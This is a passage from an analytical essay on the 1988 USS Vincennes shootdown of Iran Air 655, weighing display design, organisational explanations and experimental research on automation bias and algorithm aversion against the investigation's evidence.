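| Console operator on the Sides, from memory | 0648Z | 480 |

The speeds in the first two recollections are within three knots of the jet's and at least 60 knots above the airliner's. The speeds alone would be good evidence that the men had seen or heard the wrong aircraft's data, but both men also gave an altitude of 7,800 feet, which Fogarty traced to the airliner as it fell into the sea. They may have combined figures from different moments or picked them up from talk afterwards. The 445 knots in the ship's message may have come from the same talk, so it does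 not count as separate confirmation.

The operator on the Sides remembered a speed of 480 knots when the airliner was flying at 232, which shows that a memory of speed could be far wrong without any confusion of track numbers. The radio recordings indicate that the Vincennes's radio operators were using the right track. The cruiser's last warning on the civil distress channel gave 360 knots, although the man assigned to that channel later remembered 450. A warning broadcast on the military channel as the missiles left the ship correctly gave 385 knots.

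Rogers came to believe that the crew had confused two aircraft. Dotterway (1992), an Air Force captain, tested his account in *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*, a master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School. She interviewed Rogers and took data from the unclassified investigation and a Senate hearing. Using plots, regression and correlation, she compared the altitudes and speeds that witnesses remembered with those in the system. She found support for Rogers's argument and concluded that stress had mattered less than the investigators thought. In her view, the main failure was that the crew did not tell the two aircraft apart, because they lacked feedback that would have corrected the mistake.

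Her method can show that the recollections resemble the jet's data more than the airliner's, but not where a witness got his figure. The witnesses had also talked to one another before they testified. *The Vicennes incident*, an article she wrote with her supervisor, Nancy Roberts, more than five years after the shootdown, is more cautious. It presents the exchange of track numbers as one possible explanation of the confusion over the flight path, and uses Fogarty's unclassified data to explore how far the exchange could have contributed.

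Cox (2018), who directed the Navy's history office, wrote in *The Fog of War* that Rogers asked for an update on 4474 and heard that it was "descending, speed 450 knots". According to Cox, this was true of a Navy jet descending to an aircraft carrier. Fogarty's timeline does not include this exchange and gives only one altitude for the jet, which cannot show a descent. The report also does not list the internal circuits among the recorded channels. Cox cited the Fogarty report and a 2012 book by the historian David Crist as sources. The exchange may have come from later testimony or interviews, but the 1988 report does not support it.

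The timing is also a problem for this explanation, because by the times in the report, the system had dropped 4474 by about 0653:45Z at the latest, just before the false reports of descent reached the captain. The jet's data could have influenced the man who remembered a descent beginning 25 to 20 miles out, because 4474 was in the system at about that time. They explain less well what the tactical information coordinator reported in the final half-minute. He also remembered that the airliner's number had changed to 4131 while it was still more than 30 miles away.

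Fogarty considered the data link, Link 11, and concluded that "a LINK-11 track crossover problem did not occur" because no two aircraft had carried the track number 4131 at the same time. That finding is correct, but it does not address Rogers's argument, which concerns a number passing to a second aircraft after the first had given it up. Better software could have warned the crew of the change. The reuse of 4474 was therefore a weakness in the system and may have misled someone, but the evidence that it caused the reports of descent is weak.

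### The correct figures and the other ship

The most direct objection to blaming the displays is that the consoles showed the correct altitude. Fogarty found that the range and altitude reports reaching the captain were also correct until the aircraft was about 15 miles away. So the crew read the same screens correctly for most of the engagement, even during the gunfire and the hard turn. Crist could reasonably say that the adviser needed only to glance at his read-out, and his failure to do so may have had more to do with trust in his colleagues than with the equipment.

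But a poor display can raise the chance of a mistake without misleading its users every time, so a crew can use it correctly for six minutes and still err in the seventh. However, a single engagement cannot show how much the display raised that chance. Measuring that would require many crews to face the same problem with different displays.

The Sides looks like such a comparison. Its crew saw the same aircraft using older, simpler equipment, and its captain judged the aircraft harmless. Rochlin (1990), who studied high-risk organisations at Berkeley, considered the contrast significant, writing in *Iran Air Flight 655 and the USS Vincennes* that the two ships had faced "precisely the same circumstances" and that only the one with the advanced system had failed.

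The Sides was in a somewhat different situation from the Vincennes. The airliner was flying towards the Vincennes but would pass the Sides at a distance, and the Sides was not fighting gunboats. In explaining his judgement, the captain of the Sides cited the distance at which the aircraft would pass him, the F-14's limited ability to attack ships, the absence of radar emissions, and precedent. He had noted an altitude of 11,000 feet, but Fogarty did not record it among the reasons. Cox, writing 30 years later, did include the steady climb.

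The simpler equipment did not prevent errors either. Crew members on the Sides remembered transponder codes of 6700, 6707 and 6710 instead of 6760. Two of them said they had identified the aircraft as a civil flight and told their tactical action officer, who did not remember hearing it. The case of the Sides shows that a crew could reach the right answer without Aegis, but the crew of the Vincennes might still have made the same mistake with the Sides's screens.

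### Changes to the displays

Fogarty recommended modest changes to the displays. Besides the change to the range gate, he wanted the Navy to reconsider the large screens so that operators could choose to show altitude on them. Crowe went further and called for more human engineering, meaning design that takes account of how people perceive and decide. He wanted the vital data on the large screens so that the captain and his assistants would not have to "shift their attention back and forth between displays".

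These requests are evidence that senior officers saw a defect, but weaker evidence that it caused the shootdown, because an investigator can recommend an improvement that would not have changed the outcome. Crowe himself thought it unlikely that the altitude report alone had determined the decision to fire.

The Navy also responded to the shootdown by starting a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress, or TADMUS. Its researchers studied how teams in a combat information center make decisions, and built a prototype decision-support system that they tested with naval officers in simulated engagements. The prototype displayed a contact's recent history alongside its current data, and showed the evidence for and against treating the contact as a threat. Both features address problems the Vincennes crew faced. An operator could see a climb without remembering earlier figures,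 and evidence that the contact was not an F-14 would have stayed on the screen beside the evidence that it was. Such trials can provide the comparison between displays that the shootdown lacks, although officers in a simulator know that no lives are at stake.

### Rochlin: a ship prepared for control

Rochlin traced the fault further back, to the kind of organisation the Navy had built around Aegis. He borrowed a distinction between control and management from the political scientist Martin Landau. Control requires correct information and a model that covers every possible situation. The people in charge compare events with the model and correct any deviation. Management accepts some uncertainty. People work with rough models and revise them as they go, much as an outfielder adjusts his run while the ball is in the air.

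Rochlin thought that the crew of the Sides had been managing the situation and could try out different accounts of the aircraft until one fitted. The Vincennes crew, by contrast, was equipped and trained for control, and expected uncertainty only where an enemy had created it on purpose. When the contact appeared, they treated it as a threat "within the script they were already playing". Rochlin also thought that operators of reliable machines get little practice in noticing when something is wrong.

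Rochlin drew on his research aboard aircraft carriers, where he had watched officers during exercises. There, the tactical action officer combined reports from many sources into a single picture of the battle. On the Vincennes, he argued, that officer had become one more source of information, and the captain mainly decided whether to let the missile system fire. On this view, a better altitude display would have helped only a little, because nobody had the job of asking whether the whole picture made sense.

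Rochlin rejected two of the Navy's explanations. He wrote that stress could not excuse the result, because stress is normal in battle and a warship that fails under it has failed as a weapon. He also called the claim that Aegis had worked correctly "perhaps the most misleading statement of all". If the ship, its crew and its computers together produced the wrong result, the system had failed, whether or not the hardware worked.

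One detail in Fogarty's findings supports him. In May 1988 the Vincennes trained near the Philippines against 17 attacking aircraft amid ordinary air traffic. The crew had to pick out the attackers, and they relied mainly on Mode IV, a military IFF mode, to tell friend from enemy. Mode IV was reliable in the exercise, but in the Gulf it could not distinguish an Iranian airliner from an Iranian fighter, since neither would send the American code.

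Other parts of Rochlin's argument are less secure. He had watched carriers in peacetime, not Aegis cruisers in combat. Rogers had also rearranged his own watch team for the Gulf, and that decision may have caused some of what Rochlin attributed to the technology. Rochlin's definition of failure is also too broad to identify which part of the system to change, because it counts any wrong result as a failure of the whole system.

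### Ding: decisions made before delivery

*Machine Failing*, by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, looks for the fault in how the Navy bought the system. RCA won the main Aegis contract in 1969 and developed the software by the "waterfall" method, which moves in sequence through requirements, design, coding, testing and delivery. Sailors mostly tried the system near the end, when changing its basic design was slow and expensive. Jaffe recalled that RCA would send the Navy a requirements document and then hold a single meeting of a few hours about it.

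Ding argued that this method makes accidents more likely because designers who seldom meet users produce awkward displays and fail to anticipate how people will use the equipment, and because testing comes too late for problems to be fixed easily. He thought the missing altitude indicator and the unannounced change of track number fitted this pattern. Even if the reuse of 4474 was a freak event, he wrote, the software should at least have alerted operators when it changed an aircraft's number.

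He also cited a report by the General Accounting Office, which audits spending for Congress. The report came out three weeks after the shootdown, but the office had finished its interviews in March 1988, so hindsight could not have shaped the answers. The report listed many limits on the Aegis tests at RCA's site in New Jersey. The site was on land and could not fire missiles, and the version tested there differed from the one that went to sea. At the test ranges, threats came from a predictable area, and crews could guess when one was due because other aircraft left beforehand.

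Psychologists had made a similar point to Congress that autumn. Richard Pew, speaking for the American Psychological Association, testified that designers decide what to automate while defining a system's basic architecture, and he wanted them to study how operators would perform before they left that stage. Fogarty's inquiry did not examine those early design decisions. Ding counted more than 70 references to Rogers in its report and none to RCA.

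Ding's evidence shows that the altitude problem was foreseeable, which the shootdown alone could not show. It is less clear that the waterfall method was to blame. Jaffe had used similar equipment in war and was working at RCA while the design could still be changed. The company therefore had an experienced user's advice in time to act on it, but his boss rejected it. More meetings with sailors might have given Jaffe allies, but they would not have helped if the company was unwilling to listen.

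## Automation bias: definition, related errors and experiments

Rochlin and Ding blamed the people who designed and organised the system. Singer instead faulted the crew for believing the computer over better evidence. Psychologists call this kind of error automation bias, which means giving an automated aid's output more weight than it deserves instead of checking for oneself. Researchers developed the idea in the 1990s, largely by studying pilots. It is narrower than reliance on machines in general, which is often sensible when the aid is usually right.

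### Two forms of the error

*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) starts from a definition that Kathleen Mosier and colleagues gave in a 1998 study of pilots. They defined automation bias as the errors people make when they use automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", where a heuristic is a mental short cut.

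Automation bias can lead to errors of commission, in which a person acts on a wrong prompt from an automated aid, and errors of omission, in which a person misses something because the aid did not flag it. Suppose a hospital pharmacist uses software that checks prescriptions, and has the patient's record open beside it. The software wrongly classifies a 54-year-old patient as a child and recommends halving the dose. If she halves it even though the record shows the patient's age, she commits an error of commission. If the software fails to warn her of an allergy to the drug that is clearly noted in the record, and she dispenses it, she commits an error of omission.

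In both cases the record could have corrected her. Jovchevski and colleagues make accessible contrary evidence part of the definition of automation bias, so the error of a pharmacist with no record to consult would not qualify. They consider evidence accessible if someone with the expertise the job requires could have recognised the contradiction with reasonable effort. A figure three menus deep does not count if nobody had time to open the menus. They also exclude errors that an unreasonable workload forces on people. This boundary is hard to draw, because other researchers list workload and time pressure among the factors that make automation bias more likely.

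Jovchevski and colleagues call the bias weak when the person never looked at the contrary evidence, and strong when the person looked and followed the machine anyway. The British Post Office scandal resembles the strong form. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) reports that a faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters. Its users accepted its errors despite substantial evidence that it was wrong, preferring to believe that hundreds of postmasters were thieves.

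### Errors that look similar

Complacency is the error most closely related to automation bias. It means watching an automated process less carefully than one should, and so being slower to notice when it fails. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experiments and found that complacency appears when other tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not eliminate it. The pharmacist is complacent if, while answering the telephone and serving a queue, she fails to notice that the software stopped updating an hour ago, and she shows automation bias once she bases a decision on its outdated advice. The two errors overlap, and Jovchevski and colleagues accept that their weak form of automation bias has much in common with complacency.

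Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek out or favour evidence for what one already believes, with or without a machine. A pharmacist who suspects a patient of abusing painkillers may treat an early request for more as proof and skip the surgeon's note that explains it. The Navy's psychiatrist and physiologist diagnosed the Vincennes crew with a similar error, scenario fulfilment. Automation bias and confirmation bias can also combine, when a person takes a first impression from a machine and then favours evidence that supports it.

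People also trust colleagues too much. If a technician calls out the wrong body weight and the pharmacist uses it without checking, she has relied on a person. She has still relied on a person if the technician types the weight into the computer and she reads it on the screen. The case is mixed if the screen makes typed entries look like measurements, since she may then believe the figure because it appears to come from the machine.

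Algorithm aversion is the opposite mistake of rejecting an automated aid's output even though the aid is more reliable than the alternative. People often do this after seeing the aid fail. Suppose the pharmacist's software catches more mistakes than she does. She shows algorithm aversion if she dismisses a correct warning on Tuesday after a false alarm on Monday. If she never looked at the warning, she did not reject it, so this would not be algorithm aversion.

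People sometimes follow a machine they do not trust. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey in which many Canadian judges and lawyers doubted that risk-assessment software predicted behaviour well, but preferred to use it because it lowered their own professional risk. To an observer, this looks the same as automation bias, but it needs a different remedy, because teaching these judges about the software's faults would tell them nothing new.

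### The same task with and without an aid

Experimenters can separate these errors by keeping the decision the same and changing the source of advice. Histories of this research usually start with *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), in which the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick compared people who had an automated aid with people who did not. Skitka describes the experiment in detail in *Automation*, a report to NASA.

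Eighty students used a simple flight simulator. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, watched four gauges, and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Over eight trials, they had to respond to 100 events. Half the students also had a monitoring aid that announced events and recommended a response. It failed to announce six events and recommended the wrong action for six others. The experimenters told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always accurate.

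| Result | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Missed events, of the 6 the aid did not announce | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| Wrong prompts followed, of 6 | 3.92 (65%) | not applicable |
| Correct responses, of the other 88 events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses, of all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The first row is the strongest evidence of automation bias, because both groups faced the same six events with the same gauges. The students without an aid nearly always noticed the events, so they were not hard to see. The evidence on commission errors is weaker because students without an aid had no wrong prompts to follow, so the 65% has no comparison figure. A human assistant's wrong prompts might have misled as many people.

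The last row qualifies any lesson drawn from the first two, because the students with the aid did better overall. It helped them at many more events than it hurt them. An investigator who saw only the failures would conclude that the aid was harmful.

The students underestimated the aid, estimating that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%. Students made fewer errors if they thought it gave wrong prompts more often, but even a fairly sceptical group missed two in five of the events it did not announce. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports some of Skitka's explanations: people take short cuts, and they make less effort when they share a task, even with a computer.

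Professional pilots made similar errors. According to Aviation Today, nearly all the pilots in a simulated flight experiment shut down an engine after a false fire message. The experimenters had reminded them beforehand of five other signs of an engine fire, and the pilots said afterwards that the message alone was not enough to diagnose one. Jovchevski and colleagues describe another engine-fire experiment, in which an automated checklist included an incorrect instruction to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Three-quarters of the pilots using it shut down that engine, compared with a quarter of those using a traditional checklist.

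Adding a second person did not reduce errors in Skitka's experiment, in which 48 pairs of students made as many errors as 48 students working alone. Neither ordering people to verify each prompt nor displaying the word "Verify" beside it reduced errors significantly. Explaining the two kinds of error to the students in advance cut errors of commission from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but did not affect errors of omission. A trained crew might do better, since the pairs were students and the second member had multiplication problems to do.

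### Failing to look, or looking and discounting

A person who follows a wrong prompt may not have checked the gauges, or may have checked them and believed the computer instead. Skitka tried to distinguish these explanations using written scenarios about an aircraft, a car and a nuclear power station. In each, the computer and the gauges disagreed, and students read how reliable each source was before choosing which to follow. Seeing both sources, they showed no general preference for the computer, and in the aircraft scenario they mostly followed whichever source was more reliable. Skitka concluded that the errors in the simulator came from failing to check the gauges.

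In the car and power-station scenarios, one source recommended doing something and the other recommended carrying on as normal. Students tended to favour the source that recommended action, whether it was the computer or the gauges. This tendency was strongest in the power-station scenario when doing nothing might release radioactivity. In the simulator, the aid's wrong prompts had generally called for action, so a preference for acting may explain some of the apparent trust in the computer.

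Later experiments suggest that some people examine the evidence themselves and still defer to the machine. Jovchevski and colleagues report a study by Rosbach and colleagues in which 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, with and without advice from an AI system. In 67 of the 560 estimates made with the AI, the experts abandoned their own estimate for the AI's. This improved 29 estimates and made 38 correct ones wrong, so the rate of automation bias was about 7% of the 560. Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger.

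An expert who is unsure of his own estimate may be right to defer to a good system. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that trust is excessive when it exceeds what the system's real performance warrants, however confident the user feels. That standard is reasonable for judging a policy of deferring over hundreds of estimates, but less useful for judging a single decision to defer. The experts may have reasoned the same way in all 67 cases, with 38 classed as bias only because of their outcome.

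### Advice from a machine and from a person

None of these comparisons shows that people defer to machines more than to other people. To test that, experimenters have to give the same advice labelled as coming from a machine or from a person. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a trust game run by Klingbeil and colleagues in 2024, in which players judged from a partner's record whether the partner would cooperate. Among players who thought this very unlikely, 6% cooperated without advice and 44% cooperated when an AI advised them to. The same advice from a human expert had no significant effect.

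The military evidence shows a much smaller difference. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Each person looked at pictures of ten aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether each was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, the person then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The survey described the adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still undergoing testing. The advice was right or wrong at random.

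People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. Among well-tested advisers, the human analyst influenced them most, but among advisers still in testing, the AI had more influence. This result does not support the idea that people generally defer to machines, though they may expect a partly trained machine to outperform a partly trained person.

Experience with AI also mattered. Horowitz and Kahn combined knowledge, familiarity and use into one score. After AI advice, the predicted chance of changing an answer was 20% for people with the lowest scores, 25% in the middle range and 16% at the top. They interpret this as aversion among people who know nothing about AI, overconfidence among those who know a little, and better judgement among those who know a lot. But the figures include changes towards both right and wrong advice, so they measure influence more directly than bias.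 Participants also averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five when practising, close to the 2.5 expected from guessing, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice from any source.

### The West Point experiment

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to future army officers. In May 2025 they invited 529 cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point, and 236 completed the survey. They compared these cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or under and had some university education.

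The researchers measured automation bias in the five easier rounds, in which a participant could check the advice against the picture. They counted a trial as automation bias if the participant switched to a wrong answer that the AI had recommended, and as algorithm aversion if the participant did not follow correct AI advice.

| Measure | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
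| Switched to a wrong AI answer, share of easier trials with AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Predicted chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Did not follow correct AI advice, share of easier trials with AI advice | 45.1% | 44.4% |
| Changed answer after AI advice | 12.1% | 6.5% |
| Changed answer after human advice | 11.1% | 6.1% |

The second and third rows describe the same behaviour. The percentages in the third are about twice as high mainly because that calculation leaves out the trials in which the AI was right. It also adjusts for age, sex, practice score, experience with AI and attitudes towards it. On either measure, the cadets made this error less than half as often as the public. The estimates are fairly imprecise because the cadets made only 20 errors in total. The 95% confidence interval for their 8.3% runs from 4.4% to 12.1%.

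The last two rows matter most for judging what automation adds. Neither group changed its answers significantly more often when advised by an AI than by a human analyst. The adviser's testing did affect the cadets, who changed 8.5% of their answers when the adviser was well tested and 4.6% when it was not. In this task, most of what the researchers call automation bias may be a readiness to take advice from any source.

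Kahn and colleagues, who cite the Vincennes as a case of harm from algorithm aversion, concluded that aversion was far more common than automation bias in both groups. Their figures for aversion are hard to accept as they stand. They say they selected trials in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer. But 702 people each had five easier rounds, with a four-in-nine chance of AI advice in each, which would produce about 1,560 trials with advice, whether or not it contradicted the first answer. The paper counts 1,592, so its total seems to include people who were right from the start, received matching AI advice, and kept their answer, which is not aversion. The researchers also warn that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own judgement.

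The comparison also cannot show that military training protects people. The two surveys were three years apart, and chatbots became widely familiar in between. The cadets were volunteers from one American institution, while the public sample came from nine countries. The design gave neither group an opportunity to make errors of omission. The cadets looked at a still picture for ten seconds with nothing at stake, conditions very different from those an officer faces in combat.

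### A checklist for a single accident

In an experiment, the researcher knows the right answer, sees many decisions and controls who receives which advice. An accident investigator has one decision to study and often only the survivors' memory of it. To call that decision a case of automation bias, the investigator needs evidence on five points.

1. An automated output existed. It can be a recommendation, a label or a reading that the machine produced, or the silence of an alarm that should have sounded. Text that a colleague typed into the system is the colleague's statement.

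2. The output was wrong or incomplete. A person who misreads a correct figure has made some other mistake.

3. The person relied on the output. It is not enough that he believed the same thing as the machine, because he may have believed it already or heard it from someone else. A log of button presses can show what he called up, but not what persuaded him.

4. Better evidence was available, and he had the time and training to use it. This point is in dispute over Lavender, software that the Israeli military used in Gaza to list suspected combatants. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that if analysts had only seconds to approve each target, the resulting deaths came from misuse of the system and not from automation bias. Kahn and colleagues think the reports of such short reviews were probably incorrect.

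5. He would have trusted a human source less. The best evidence would be how he treated similar reports from people on the same day, or how comparable crews behave in a simulator when the same message comes from a person.

Few accident records contain anything on the fifth point, and the usual definitions do not require it. A case that meets the first four still involves relying too heavily on an aid. But without evidence on the fifth, nobody can say that the automation changed the outcome, and the West Point results give little reason to assume that it did.

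## Whether the crew over-trusted or disregarded machine data

Two publications give opposite accounts of what Aegis did. The Stanley Center, a US policy organisation, writes in an article on military automation that Aegis misidentified the airliner as a fighter and that the crew trusted the system too much to challenge it. Kahn and colleagues write in their 2026 study of West Point cadets that Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected this output.

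The crew made at least three separate mistakes: they identified the aircraft as an F-14, attached a Mode II code to it, and reported that it was descending. An explanation that fits one may not fit the others, so each must be checked separately against the conditions for automation bias. A mistake counts as algorithm aversion only if someone noticed a correct output and refused to accept it.

### The F-14 identification

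When the identification supervisor announced a possible F-14 at 0650Z, the Aegis file on the contact recorded a climb, a Mode III code and the operator's label "unknown assumed enemy", but no aircraft type.

Some of the crew may already have suspected a military aircraft. The tactical information coordinator remembered hearing of a possible F-4 taking off from Bandar Abbas and relaying the report over a radio net. The air-warfare adviser and another man believed that staff in the ship's signals-intelligence compartment had reported F-14s, and a third man believed they had reported planes scrambling. The timeline in the U.S. Department of Defense report places these remembered reports at 0647Z, but some of its times are estimates. Fogarty thought the compartment's staff had probably raised the first alarm. Crist noted that they had denied doing so and gave more weight to the supervisor's announcement.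 Either way, several people thought the warning had come from intelligence specialists. The adviser even took it as support that nobody in the compartment later contradicted the report.

The supervisor said "possible F-14", but others soon dropped the "possible". The recorded warnings on the military distress channel addressed an "unidentified Iranian aircraft" at 0649Z, an "Iranian fighter" at 0651Z and an "Iranian F-14" at 0652Z. Meanwhile, the operator on the civil channel kept calling it unknown or unidentified. Aegis had produced nothing new to justify the change on the military channel.

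This episode does not fit automation bias, because no machine output identified the aircraft as an F-14. A crew member who saw the operator's label on the large screen might have mistaken it for the computer's output, but the witnesses reported hearing the identification over the internal circuits or across the room.

The shootdown does not fit algorithm aversion either, since there was no machine identification to reject. The nearest thing to a rejected output was the climb noticed by the officer who called out "possible COMAIR". He was probably the officer keeping the log behind the large screens, who had no console but could see the adviser's read-out. If so, he may have taken the altitude from the read-out that the adviser did not check. Rogers and the adviser heard a colleague suggest that the aircraft might be an airliner, but the report does not show that either of them knew the suggestion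 rested on Aegis data and distrusted it for that reason.

### The Mode II code

The code 1100 on the supervisor's remote control indicator probably came from a military aircraft at the airfield, not from the airliner. In this case the machine data was misleading, and the supervisor acted on it. Crist wrote that from that moment the adviser, the coordinator and the junior officer nominally directing the air-warfare team were convinced they faced an F-14, although the signal did not return. Rogers later listed the code among 16 indicators that had led him to declare the aircraft hostile. But Fogarty thought Mode IV was the only IFF mode that could settle whether to engage, and Crowe called a Mode II reply "only one piece in the puzzle".

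The crew also had better evidence than the single reply on one panel. The standing rule that made Aegis query each contact once a minute covered Mode II as well as Mode III, so the airliner had several more chances to give a military reply, but its file never recorded one. Anyone who selected the track could see on the character read-out which modes the aircraft had answered in, and the ship's combat systems coordinator said he never saw Mode II. The crew therefore gave more weight to one reply than to repeated queries that had produced no military reply.

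This is the strongest evidence from the Vincennes itself that someone trusted a machine too much, but it has two weaknesses. First, the panel was probably showing a real reply from a real aircraft, and the supervisor mistakenly attributed it to the airliner. The output was arguably still incomplete, because it did not make the source of the reply clear. Second, the contrary evidence was weak. The coordinator checked, as a careful operator should, but the Mode III reply he received did not rule out a fighter. Crowe pointed out that the F-4s that threatened US ships on 18 April had not answered in any mode.

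The supervisor's mistake comes close to automation bias, but most of his colleagues relied on his announcement rather than the panel, though a few later said they had seen the code themselves. Little evidence suggests that he or they would have doubted a person more. The crew had just as readily believed a spoken report attributed to the signals-intelligence compartment, though the compartment may never have made it.

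### The reports of descent

Aegis recorded the aircraft climbing steadily, and the coordinator's own read-out would have shown this. He nevertheless reported over the internal circuit that the aircraft was descending.

He said he spoke in every gap on the circuit because he feared the officers around the captain were "forgetting about the guy coming in" while they fought the boats, and he was reportedly shouting by the end. His reports reached people who could not check them. The operator managing the ship's radar remembered hearing that the aircraft had dropped 5,000 or 6,000 feet, but told investigators that his own console did not show altitude.

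When crew members reported that the aircraft was descending and speeding up at short range, the adviser could have checked, but he passed the descent on to Rogers as a fact. "I had no reason to doubt them," he said. He told the investigators he had come to realise that "data to me doesn't mean anything", because he had reacted to people he had worked with and knew to be reliable.

In his remark about data, the adviser was describing afterwards how he had made a split-second recommendation, though the remark sounds like contempt for the computer when read alone. He did not say that he had read the altitude and disbelieved it, or that he thought Aegis unreliable. He trusted his colleagues too much and, by his own account, never looked at the altitude. His mistake was therefore not algorithm aversion, nor was it automation bias, because the machine's altitude was right and he did not use it.

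Rogers was one step further from the data, as he did not normally work from his own read-out. He had arranged the watch so that the adviser would filter the air picture for him, and he used what the Navy calls command by negation, in which subordinates carry on unless the commander overrules them. Rogers testified that his confidence in the adviser, who had served in the ship for five years, "confirmed to me that the aircraft was, in fact, a threat". In July 1988 Rogers had said he relied on information from Aegis, but he received most of that information by voice.

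Crist and Crowe disagreed about whether the adviser had been careless. Crist complained that an experienced officer had relied on "one or two second class petty officers" and his own preconceptions when he could have glanced at a screen. Crowe replied that nobody can double-check every report in battle and relying on the team was "an absolute necessity". But he also wanted the adviser or the air-warfare coordinator to confirm important reports, especially those that changed how the situation looked just as the captain was about to fire. Fogarty also blamed the arrangement of the watch. The adviser had to speak for the ship on the radio net to Bahrain, which made it harder for him to assess the aircraft independently.

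The adviser said he believed his colleagues because he knew them and had worked with them. A defender of the over-trust reading could reply that he believed them because they sat at Aegis consoles. A petty officer calling out an altitude seems to be reading an instrument, so people who trust the instrument may be more likely to believe him. None of the quoted testimony rules this out.

### Confidence in Aegis outside the ship

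Two officers who were not aboard the Vincennes provide better evidence that trust in Aegis made the crew's reports more credible. One was Commander David Carlson, captain of the frigate Sides, who judged the contact to be a civil airliner. According to Cox, Carlson did not transmit his assessment because he assumed that the Aegis radar on the Vincennes gave a better picture than his own.

If Cox is right, Carlson reached the correct conclusion with older equipment but kept it to himself because of the newer system's reputation. He did not believe the F-14 report, so he did not make the error that experimenters usually count as automation bias. But his confidence in the newer system would have had much the same effect by discouraging him from challenging a mistake.

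The Vincennes's computers sent the other ships altitudes of 8,500, 10,500 and 12,500 feet over the data link as the airliner approached. The Aegis data available to the Sides therefore agreed with Carlson's view that the aircraft was climbing. The F-14 identification came by voice from the adviser on the command net.

Cox wrote 30 years later, and Fogarty's account of Carlson's reasoning does not mention the assumption about Aegis. Carlson may also have stayed silent out of deference to rank and command, which would have had little to do with automation. At 0651Z the Vincennes received orders to take tactical control of the Sides, so the crew calling the aircraft a fighter was now directing his ship.

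Fogarty wrote in 1988 that Rear Admiral Less, the task force commander in Bahrain, had agreed to the engagement partly because of his confidence in Rogers and "in the capability of the AEGIS system". Less had no usable data link, so he could not see the track and had only the adviser's spoken reports. Seeing the altitude on the link might have made him hesitate. His trust in the system made him more willing to accept a description of the aircraft that the system's data did not support.

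### The claim that Aegis identified an airliner

The 2026 study cites *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a policy brief that Kahn wrote two years earlier with different co-authors. The brief is more cautious about the crew, saying that Aegis had identified a civilian aircraft climbing after take-off but that the crew "did not seem to recognize the information". The 2026 study says the crew "rejected" the output. Only the later version describes algorithm aversion, because failing to recognise information is different from deciding against it.

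Both versions say that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian. The brief cites a 2018 article by Anthony Tingle in the naval magazine Proceedings for this claim. The brief also cites the Fogarty report, but for the crew's stress and not for the identification. Crowe's statement that the Navy had never advertised Aegis as able to identify aircraft types directly contradicts the claim.

The brief's table of Aegis functions does not support the claim either. According to the table, a user in manual operation evaluates a radar track and assigns an identity such as friend, unknown or hostile. With automatic identification rules switched on, the system assigns the identity from location, speed, course and IFF. Such a rule could be written to recognise airliners, but the Fogarty report describes none, and an operator had entered the identity in the airliner's file.

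A weaker version of the claim is defensible. The Aegis data included a civil transponder code, a steady climb and a position inside an air route, and a person might well have concluded from these that the aircraft was an airliner. Fogarty probably had this in mind when he wrote that Rogers might not have fired on the system's data alone. Even in this version, the crew failed to draw a conclusion from the data rather than rejecting one that the computer had already reached.

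The brief uses the Vincennes to show that the Navy favours human judgement over automation, whereas the Army had taught its Patriot crews to trust their system. As evidence, it quotes a Navy training manual's warning that IFF equipment may malfunction. The manual dates from 1991, three years after the shootdown, so it cannot show what this crew had learned. The passage also tells officers to assume that a contact is an enemy if time is short and the correct IFF reply does not come. An officer who followed that advice would still shoot at an airliner in those circumstances, despite being sceptical of the equipment.

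An endnote in the brief mentions other possible causes, including the design of the Aegis displays, confirmation bias, and framing errors, in which the way people first describe a problem affects how they judge it. The 2026 study leaves these out.

### Scenario fulfilment

Neither reading explains why the coordinator reported a descent while the aircraft was climbing. The Navy's psychiatrist and physiologist suggested scenario fulfilment as an explanation. In the passage Crist quoted, a person convinced of one account "may reject incongruent data" and misperceive things in ways that keep the account consistent.

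According to the theory, intelligence reports had led the crew to expect an Iranian attack, possibly with F-14s, and the Mode II announcement then convinced the coordinator that this aircraft was an F-14. It flew towards the ship and its pilot ignored the warnings, as an attacker might. Under stress, the coordinator came to perceive the descent that an attack seemed to require. Fogarty wrote that the coordinator appeared to have distorted the data in "an unconscious attempt" to make it fit the scenario.

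Fogarty added a reason why colleagues followed the coordinator and accepted his reports. The coordinator thought the junior officer directing the air-warfare team was inexperienced and weak, so he began to act as a leader himself.

The crew did have strong expectations. The adviser admitted that the holiday warning, the F-14s at Bandar Abbas, the Iranian patrol plane and the fight with the boats had all influenced him. He also knew that the crew had previously seen an Iranian F-14 use the code 1100. The altitudes that witnesses remembered follow a pattern as well:

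| Witness | Range (nautical miles) | Remembered altitude (feet) | Altitude in the system (feet) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air-warfare adviser | 38 to 40 | 9,800 | about 4,000 |
| Air controller | 30 | 9,000 | about 7,000 |
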